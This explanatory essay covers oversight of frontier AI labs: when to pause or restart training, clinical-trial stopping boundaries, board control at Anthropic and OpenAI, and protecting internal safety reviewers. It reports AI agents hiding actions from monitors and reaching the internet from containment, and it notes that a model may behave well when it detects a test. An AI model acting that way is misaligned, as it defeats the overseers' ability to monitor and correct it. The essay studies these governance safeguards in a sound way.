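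These tests were more convincing than checks that found nothing, because they showed that the attackers were competent. But the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as finding only that there was no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out a difficult route, like those the agents had found in July.

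Outsiders had examined OpenAI's systems too, but they didn't decide when training could resume. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its public products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after the restart.

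The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also depended on a private standard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI evidently applied a standard and held back the release because of it, but again did not publish the threshold. TechRadar expected a revised model to follow soon (*OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, 2026).

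### How clinical trials do it

Medical researchers have decades of practice deciding when to halt a costly project. A drug's maker wants its trial to succeed, patients may be harmed while it runs, and early results can mislead in either direction. Many large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring board of doctors and statisticians who have no financial stake in the drug. The board reviews the results at intervals, while the maker and the doctors treating the patients usually can't see them.

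The board has a charter that sets out who sits on it, when it will review the data and what would lead it to recommend stopping the trial. The trial's organisers settle these rules before the board sees any comparative results. The board usually only advises the sponsor, the company or institution running the trial, which makes the decision. But a sponsor that ignored a warning would have to explain why to ethics committees and to the regulator whose approval it needs to sell the drug.

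Checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false result. If a drug has no effect, one test at the usual standard has a 5% chance of wrongly showing one. If the board applies that test at five evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one false result rises to about 14%. The board therefore needs a stricter standard at each look to keep the total chance at 5%.

In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used solution. Let Z be the difference between the treatment groups divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference tends to vary by chance. With five planned looks, the board considers stopping at look k if

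|Z| ≥ 2.04 × √(5/k).

Using 2.04 keeps the total chance of a false result at 5%. The calculation is 2.04 × √5 = 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 × √1.25 = 2.28 at the fourth.

| Look | Share of the data | Z needed to stop | Chance of such a result at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
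| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

An early result has to be overwhelming, because a few unusual patients can easily distort a small sample. By the last look, the standard is only slightly stricter than it would be for a single test, even though the board has already looked four times.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that doctors were already prescribing to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. In April 1989 the trial's board recommended stopping two of them. Of 730 patients taking the two drugs, 56 had died, against 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The death rates were 7.7% and 3.0%. The standard error of the difference was about 1.2 percentage points, which gives a Z of about 3.9.

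The trial had its own stopping rules. Under the five-look boundary above, its result would have justified stopping at the second look but not at the first, even though chance alone would produce so large a difference in fewer than one in 10,000 trials. Missing the boundary at the first look would have been a terrible reason to keep giving patients the drugs. Boards therefore treat the boundaries as guidelines, and many charters require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

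### What carries over to AI

An emergency halt should not have to meet an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which would require the strongest evidence at the start, when staff know least, whereas the 30-minute rule rightly requires almost none. The boundary is more useful for deciding when to restart. A developer that wants to resume is claiming that its safeguards work, much as a drug company claims that its drug works, and both are tempted to keep testing until they get the answer they want.

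Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing a round of tests by luck. If the developer may run five separate rounds and restart after any pass, the chance of restarting the unsafe system is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Publishing the pass mark in advance doesn't prevent this unless the developer also limits the number of attempts or makes each one harder to pass.

An O'Brien-Fleming boundary for restarting could work as follows, again with invented numbers. A company considers its containment unsafe if 5% or more of attempted break-outs succeed. It plans 1,000 attempts in five batches of 200. If the true rate is exactly 5%, each batch should produce about 10 successful break-outs, with a standard deviation of

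√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.08.

The boundary requires the running total of successful attempts to be at least 4.56 × 3.08, or about 14, below the number expected from an unsafe system. After the first batch the expected number is only 10, so the company can't restart then even if every attempt fails. It may restart after 400 attempts if no more than 5 have succeeded, after 600 if no more than 15 have, after 800 if no more than 25 have, and after all 1,000 if no more than 35 have. Across all these checks, an unsafe system would have roughly a 2.5% chance of passing, half the trial's 5% because only unusually good results count.

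This calculation assumes that the system stays the same throughout. AI development differs most from a drug trial in this respect, because researchers don't normally reformulate a drug halfway through. OpenAI's engineers repaired flaws as the attacking agents found them, which was the purpose of the exercise, but the attempts before each repair were made on a system that no longer exists. To use the boundary, the company would have to finish its repairs and start a new count, then start again if the new tests led to a major repair.

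The attempts also have to be reasonably independent of one another, because a hundred agents that try the same trick provide much less information than a hundred that try different ones. A model may also behave well because it detects signs of a test, whereas a monitoring board's observation doesn't change how a patient's heart behaves.

A 5% success rate would be intolerable if one break-out could cause a disaster, and showing that the rate is very low takes many attempts. If n attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% level of confidence. So 100 failed attempts are compatible with a rate of 3%, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a success. An AI company will also always have to judge whether its tests resemble the real danger, because it hopes to act before there is any harm to count, whereas a clinical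 trial board can compare deaths as they accumulate.

Most of the institutional design of clinical trials doesn't depend on statistics. An AI company could appoint reviewers with no stake in the launch, give them results before its executives see them, and agree in a charter what evidence would allow work to resume. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could take on this role if OpenAI published the committee's charter and gave the committee authority over training as well as releases. Reviewers at an American AI company would still lack the backing of a regulator, which trial boards have, because a developer that ignored them would not need anyone's approval to sell its model.

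The reviewers would also be too slow for emergencies. Trial boards often meet only every few months, whereas OpenAI's agents reached the internet a day after their tests resumed in July. Whoever is on duty has to be able to order a halt at any hour, and the reviewers' consent should be required only for restarting.

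## Who controls the board that makes the final decision

An engineer on duty can halt a test, but the engineer's superiors can overrule the halt. The board makes the final decision. Whoever elects the directors can also replace them, so a director who votes for a long and expensive pause may lose the seat to someone who will vote to end it.

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it pointed out that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares. These arrangements push a board towards financial returns. Anthropic has therefore given the independent trust the right to choose most of its directors. At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation chooses all the directors of the public benefit corporation. These rights only let the trust and the foundation choose the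 people who have the power to halt a model, so they are of little use if those people can't exercise that power.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board was highly independent in 2023. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the business, its members had no duty to increase investors' profits, and they chose their own successors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat or vote.

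On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with them. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes the pressure the board then faced from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held shares in a company worth more than $80 billion. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. One was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

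Nobody had overruled the directors, and they had the legal right to stay, but the company would have had hardly any employees. Staff and investors could put the same pressure on a board that ordered an unpopular pause, and no clause about who elects the directors would prevent it.

The dispute was not about a pause, though. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. A board that halted one model and could show its staff the test results might well do better than these directors, who dismissed a popular chief executive and explained very little in public.

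Anthropic's investors and customers asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see it happening.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

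Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. They began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale exceeded the previous record, SpaceX's $75 billion in June.

The prospectus for the sale, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of share, two of which determine who controls the board. The trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but gives it no vote on ordinary shareholder business and no claim on profits. Seven co-founders hold the only Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose.

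The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Business partners hold Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry a vote only on a few matters.

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express. Any four of the seven can therefore direct the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. The seven own about 10% of the company between them, which means that four people with roughly 6% of the shares can outvote everyone else. Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is one of the seven, so he helps choose directors who oversee his own work.

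The board has seven seats. The rules in the table come from Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, and the names come from loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The names show who held the corresponding seats in early October, before the sale.

| Seats | Who fills them | Who can remove the director | In early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
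| Three | The trust | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan |
| Three | Other shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote | The same shareholders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi |
| One | The trust, if the board's nominating committee consents | The trust, if the committee consents | Vacant |

The seventh seat matters most because it can decide the vote when the other six directors are evenly split. Suppose the founders want to release a model and the trustees want to halt it. The trust can replace three directors with people who share its view, but it needs a fourth vote. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trust loses four to three, and it can't remove that director unless the nominating committee agrees. Head Topics reports that the founders are likely to control that committee, and one of them, Anthropic's president Daniela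 Amodei, sits on it.

Nasdaq normally requires the committee to be made up of independent directors. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects most of the board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules. The trust's power over the board therefore legally allows a founder to help block the trust's choice for the deciding seat.

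The arrangement also restrains the founders, who can't fill the seventh seat or dismiss its occupant without the trust. That director may be the hardest of the seven for either side to intimidate.

The charter gave the trust a majority on Anthropic's board, but the trust did not have that majority in practice while one seat was vacant. Jay Kreps, a director the trust had chosen, left in May 2026, and the board still had only six directors in early October. According to loops, the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided a three-to-three vote on a pause.

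### The case for and against the founders' share

The founders' share of the votes protects a pause that they want, because investors angry about a delayed product can't vote them out. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports the company's warning that the structure could also obstruct an unwelcome merger. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also warned investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, and anyone who buys shares after reading that will find it harder to complain about a pause later.

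The share gives no protection if the founders want to continue. They have a lot of money at stake, even though the Class F share pays them nothing. Bond (2026), in *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*, reports that each founder made about $280 million in the sale and still holds shares worth about $23 billion. If a long pause took 10% off the share price, each founder would lose about $2.3 billion on paper, while a trustee would lose nothing on the trust's share. Even after giving away 80% of their wealth, as they have pledged, each founder would be about $460 million poorer.

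Dario Amodei argues that safety and commercial success support each other. He told an audience before trading opened that if Anthropic could make the right choices and still prosper, "others in our industry will be inspired to do the same." That may be true for most decisions, but a pause is the most expensive safety measure a developer has. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters that the real test would come when the public benefit became expensive. She also worried that people who sincerely believe their work benefits humanity might not ask how to measure the benefit.

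thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to run it only after enough of them have left. His criticism of the trust itself is that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trust's membership supports his argument. The first five trustees, whom Anthropic's board chose in 2023, included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. Of these, only Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive, remains. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists the other current trustees as of October 2026: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, who filled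 one of two vacancies. They are distinguished and have no obvious reason to please Anthropic, but none of them made a career of studying how AI systems fail, so they would depend heavily on others to tell them when a model was dangerous.

### How the trust could lose its powers

Shareholders can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust under its original terms. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes three ways to amend the trust. They helped design it as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know it well but are unlikely to be neutral.

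- The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors can agree on one, but only until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough majority of shareholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic has called the last of these a "failsafe". It described the trust as an experiment and didn't want to be stuck with a design that failed. It also made the required majority grow as the trust gained power, because it expected the need for adjustment to shrink and the stakes to rise. That is a reasonable way to bind a company before anyone knows how well the arrangement will work. But investors would be most tempted to use the failsafe just when the trust was causing them trouble, for instance by insisting on a long pause.

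Outsiders can't tell how hard it would be for shareholders to override the trust, because Anthropic hasn't published the trust agreement. loops found nothing in the charter in force in October that would let them do so, and converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. The failsafe that allows an override must therefore be in the unpublished agreement.

From his reading of the prospectus, thezvi concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees get special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, which favours people who have given up some of their financial interest. Even so, if thezvi is right, Anthropic's staff could help the founders defeat the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat the board in 2023.

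The trust may also lose its Class T share. According to The Standard, Anthropic has planned for the share disappearing or passing to someone who isn't bound by the company's mission. Directors would still have a legal duty to follow the charter's provisions on its public purpose, but the trust could no longer do its job of picking directors who take that duty seriously.

The founders' share will end too, once most of the seven have left. The board will then split into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. Even if there were no trust, a hostile investor would need at least two annual elections to replace most of a seven-member board. The delay also protects directors, whether they have ordered a pause or refused one.

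### OpenAI's foundation and its two boards

The OpenAI Foundation has a simpler and stronger right. According to Not For Private Gain, it alone appoints the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation, and it can remove them. The right comes with a special share called Class N, a name Anthropic also uses for shares with almost no votes. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create any other stock that votes on directors. The foundation doesn't need a committee to approve its choices, and no founder holds a share that outvotes it.

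The weakness is that the foundation and the company have almost the same directors. As of September 2026, every member of the foundation's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, also sat on the company's. If the company's directors let a dangerous training run continue, the power to dismiss them would lie with a board made up almost entirely of those same directors. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require these directors to take annual training on their separate duties to the two organisations. The training may help an honest director, but it gives none of them a reason to vote for their own dismissal.

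The agreements also required OpenAI to appoint, within a year of the October 2025 restructuring, a second director who serves only on the foundation's board. In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not named one. The company had appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince as directors in July, but it put them on both boards. Both men run companies that are important OpenAI customers. A second foundation-only director would give Kolter an ally who could second a motion or demand a record of a disagreement, though the two of them would still be a small minority.

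The overlap has some benefit, because directors who attend the company's meetings hear about its problems at first hand, whereas a separate board could easily end up running a charity and knowing nothing about the models. In 2023 the foundation's predecessor had outsiders on its board and full legal control, but it still had to reinstate Altman after firing him. Altman is the only employee among the current directors.

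But the company does not seem to see the foundation as its overseer. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may be less revealing than critics think. But the foundation's hiring also suggests this. By September it had recruited people to give money away, but it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the company.

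The foundation's shares were then worth nearly $200 billion. A pause that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the foundation about $20 billion that it could have spent on medical research and other good causes. Even under the mission-only rule for safety issues, a director could argue in good faith that the mission includes those grants.

### The two structures compared

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
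|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | Three alone, a fourth with a committee's consent | All |
| Overlap with the company's board | None among the trustees named in October 2026 | Everyone but Kolter in September 2026 |
| Financial stake | None from its share | Nearly $200 billion |
| Who can weaken its rights | Shareholders with a large enough majority | The company, with the foundation's written approval |
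| Who can take it to court | The company, and large long-standing shareholders | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Power to halt a model from the share itself | None | None |

Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company they oversee than OpenAI's foundation is, but the foundation has firmer rights. OpenAI also has the stronger arrangement in the row on courts, because its foundation answers to public officials. Morley and colleagues name only the company and certain shareholders as able to enforce Anthropic's trust, and they may be content for the trustees to do nothing while the company takes a reckless risk.

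Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account only up to a point. He compares its position with that of Twitter's directors in 2022, who had to choose between resisting Elon Musk and selling to him at a high price. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors might have had to weigh more than the price. That duty would have given them a reason to refuse, but refusing would still have meant giving up the money Musk offered.

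### From choosing directors to halting a model

For the trust to stop a model against the wishes of Anthropic's chief executive, the trustees must first learn of the danger. They may request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. They must then persuade the directors to act or replace those who refuse. The board must vote for a halt and, if the chief executive won't carry it out, replace him with someone who will. Anthropic told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not itself remove the chief executive or any other employee, and NDTV Profit finds no such power in the prospectus either.

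The trust's right to approve some of Anthropic's Risk Reports is more direct, but it comes from the company's safety policy, not the Class T share. Similarly, OpenAI's foundation has a safety committee that can halt a release, but this power does not come from the foundation's Class N share.

Changing a board is slow. The seat that Kreps left in May was still vacant more than four months later, and a decision about a test that is going wrong can't wait that long. A trust or foundation can influence such a decision only if it has already chosen directors who will support the staff member who stops the test.

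## Protecting reviewers who work inside the organisation

People who want a dangerous test to continue usually control the pay, promotion and continued employment of the employee who stops it. If reviewers expect to suffer for an unwelcome finding, some will soften or withhold it, and the directors will vote on an incomplete account. In the inequality C ≤ H + qP, pressure on reviewers lowers both q, the chance that someone notices a breach, and H, the harm the decision-maker takes into account.

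Other industries have long used internal auditors to deal with this problem, and Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should too. He relies on the Institute of Internal Auditors' model, which divides responsibility for risk into three lines. The first is the managers who build and run the product. The second is the specialists in risk, security and compliance who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

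At an AI developer, the staff who test models for dangerous capabilities belong to the second line. Without repeating the tests, an auditor would ask whether these staff tested the right version of the model, whether they had enough time, and whether they changed their conclusions after a call from an executive.

Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction and works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. He also warns that senior managers can capture the auditors, who then serve the people they are supposed to check. The usual protections for internal reviewers are mostly meant to prevent such capture, and there is a known way around each of them.

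### Who appoints the reviewer

The Institute of Internal Auditors expects a company's board to approve the appointment, pay and removal of its chief auditor. Executives then can't fill the post with a loyal subordinate or threaten to dismiss an auditor who acts independently. By contrast, OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the company's Safety Advisory Group.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company chooses and manages its own reviewers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs on its behalf. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and supervised these employees. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down.

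Some Boeing employees checked aircraft designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that, in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that several of these employees knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. A delay that long could be catastrophic, but none of them told the FAA.

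In December 2020 Congress changed the rules so that the FAA must approve each new reviewer a manufacturer selects, and reviewers may talk to FAA staff directly. It is illegal for a supervisor at a maker of large airliners to interfere with reviewers' work, and the supervisor can be fined personally. Congress defined interference to include harassment, threats and giving reviewers other duties that conflict with their safety work.

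The new rules only partly protected these employees. In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation of them had left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs first. Rules about appointment don't stop managers from quietly cutting a reviewer's pay, which is one reason to give reviewers a separate budget.

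A company can also move a reviewer to other work instead of dismissing them. In July 2024 OpenAI removed Aleksander Madry as head of Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, and gave him a job on AI reasoning, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. OpenAI said he would still do core safety work, and there is no public evidence that the move was a punishment. But a rule that covered only dismissal would not have applied, so the rule also has to cover reassignment, suspension and the loss of a reviewer's staff.

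### Notice rules and fixed terms

A company can promise not to dismiss a reviewer without notice and reasons. The US government has such a rule for its inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments. The president may remove them but must first give Congress 30 days' notice. Since 2022, the notice has also had to give detailed reasons specific to the case.

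On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general with immediate effect, in emails that cited "changing priorities". Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the president had broken the law. But she refused to reinstate them, partly because the president could give the proper notice and lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later.

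The notice rule therefore didn't stop the dismissals or get the officials their jobs back after they had won the legal argument. A company's reviewers would probably fare no better, because American courts rarely force an employer to take back someone it no longer trusts, and more often award money. A developer facing a pause that costs $100 million could easily afford to compensate a reviewer.

A better rule would remove the benefit of dismissing the reviewer. A company could keep a reviewer's halt order in force after the reviewer leaves, and let only a successor approved by the independent directors lift it. An executive who dismissed the reviewer would then have to wait longer to restart work.

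Fixed terms protect a reviewer from dismissal at an awkward moment, such as the week before a launch. A company can get around this protection by keeping the terms short. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve for one year, so the leadership could replace the whole group within a year without dismissing anyone. If five reviewers instead served five-year terms, with one term ending each year, executives who wanted a friendlier majority would need three vacancies, and the third would come two years after the first. If the terms were also non-renewable, reviewers would not need to please executives to be reappointed. The remaining danger is that the company leaves seats empty.

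### A reporting line to the board

If a reviewer reports to a product manager, managers who want a launch to go ahead may soften the reviewer's warnings before passing them up. Reporting directly to the board avoids this, provided the reviewer can put items on the agenda and meet the directors without executives in the room. Executives can still get round this arrangement by persuading the reviewer to settle matters informally first, or by reorganising staff so that nobody knows enough to give the board a full account.

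The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denied the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its article.

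Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) originally repeated the claim that the team had been disbanded. Engadget apologised for the error and said it now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. He had held the job for about five months before moving to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for different risks, and The Next Web notes that this arrangement is not in dispute. OpenAI disputes only that the team has ceased to exist. For a pause, the team's name matters less than whether any of these leaders can go to the board's Safety and Security Committee without first going through Jain, which OpenAI did not specify in its statement.

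A company can reasonably spread its risk specialists across product teams. The Next Web points out that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers see problems sooner. But those specialists also work most closely with the people who want to ship. Schuett's three lines model offers a way to get both early warning and independent review, since the specialists can stay in product teams if a separate auditor examines all of them and reports to the board.

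### Access to information and the right to dissent

Reviewers can't object to what they don't know about, so it helps to give them a written right to see test results, logs and incident reports. This stops managers from showing them only the reassuring parts, though managers can still delay, provide summaries, or call the material too secret to share. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats access to technical information as one of four choices that determine how useful an audit is. The others are the audit's scope, its frequency, and whether to use employees or outsiders. Outsiders are more independent, but the company takes a greater security risk by admitting them.

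A right to record dissent protects reviewers from pressure to make a recommendation look unanimous. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, lets employees who disagree with a document refuse to endorse it and attach their reasons, so whoever signs it sees the objection. A developer could do the same with its reports on dangerous capabilities. In the cybersecurity test of June 2026, a written objection from the staff on call would have given OpenAI's leaders concerns to answer before they let the tests resume in July.

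Companies can evade this right by settling the question in conversation before anyone writes anything down. Lawyers may encourage this, because a written warning that executives ignored would be damaging evidence in a case like California's against OpenAI. The rule is stronger if each reviewer must submit a written opinion, even when they all agree. Objections then stand out less, and a missing opinion is a warning sign for the board.

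### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

These rights are of little use if reviewers can lose their jobs for exercising them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, partly in connection with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety.

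Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. Balesni wanted developers to agree not to build models whose reasoning people couldn't read. Wang had campaigned for a slower pace of AI development.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI came to dismiss the three researchers. On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom METR had hired to help analyse the attack. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous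 meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. According to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property, and that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

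Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI rejects the claim of retaliation. Its research leaders wrote in a statement on 9 October that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an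 outside evaluator (NPR, republished by KJZZ). It told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding a leak, and staff who send disappearing messages about work make an honest investigation harder. But the company has not publicly identified the information or the policies involved. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, summarising a TechCrunch report, notes that OpenAI did not directly answer questions about the policies or the circumstances. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against employees who have annoyed it.

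OpenAI has faced similar disputes before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking in April 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety document he had sent to outside researchers for comment.

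In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, observe that almost nobody could prove her dismissal was retaliation. These cases don't show that OpenAI's stated reasons were false, but colleagues who can't tell a fair dismissal from a punishment have good reason to keep quiet. Korbak says some former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders.

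Korbak wants written rules on how staff may communicate with outside evaluators. With such rules, OpenAI could have identified any rule he had broken, or he could have shown that he had followed them all. A company could also require written reasons and a review of the evidence by independent directors before it dismisses a reviewer. The three sent a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and other oversight bodies, but only after they had lost their jobs.

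### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report breaches of the law, but much of what worries AI safety staff is legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Even a 5% chance of losing those shares is an expected loss of almost $100,000, which is a lot to ask of someone who is only fairly sure that a model is dangerous.

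Newer rules partly close this gap.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the EU AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a specific danger |
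| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Not yet law |

SB 53 bars developers from using any policy or contract to prevent protected employees from making these reports, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, according to the digest of the bill on CalMatters.

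The main weakness of SB 53 is its narrow scope. An engineer who notices a danger while working on something else may not count as a protected employee. The law also protects only reports made to certain people, mainly the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act on them, so it does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for what he told METR, SB 53 would probably not protect him. The warnings that he and Balesni gave inside the company are more likely to qualify for protection, but each would need to have reasonably believed that there was a specific and substantial danger. A worry about how future models might be designed may not be specific enough.

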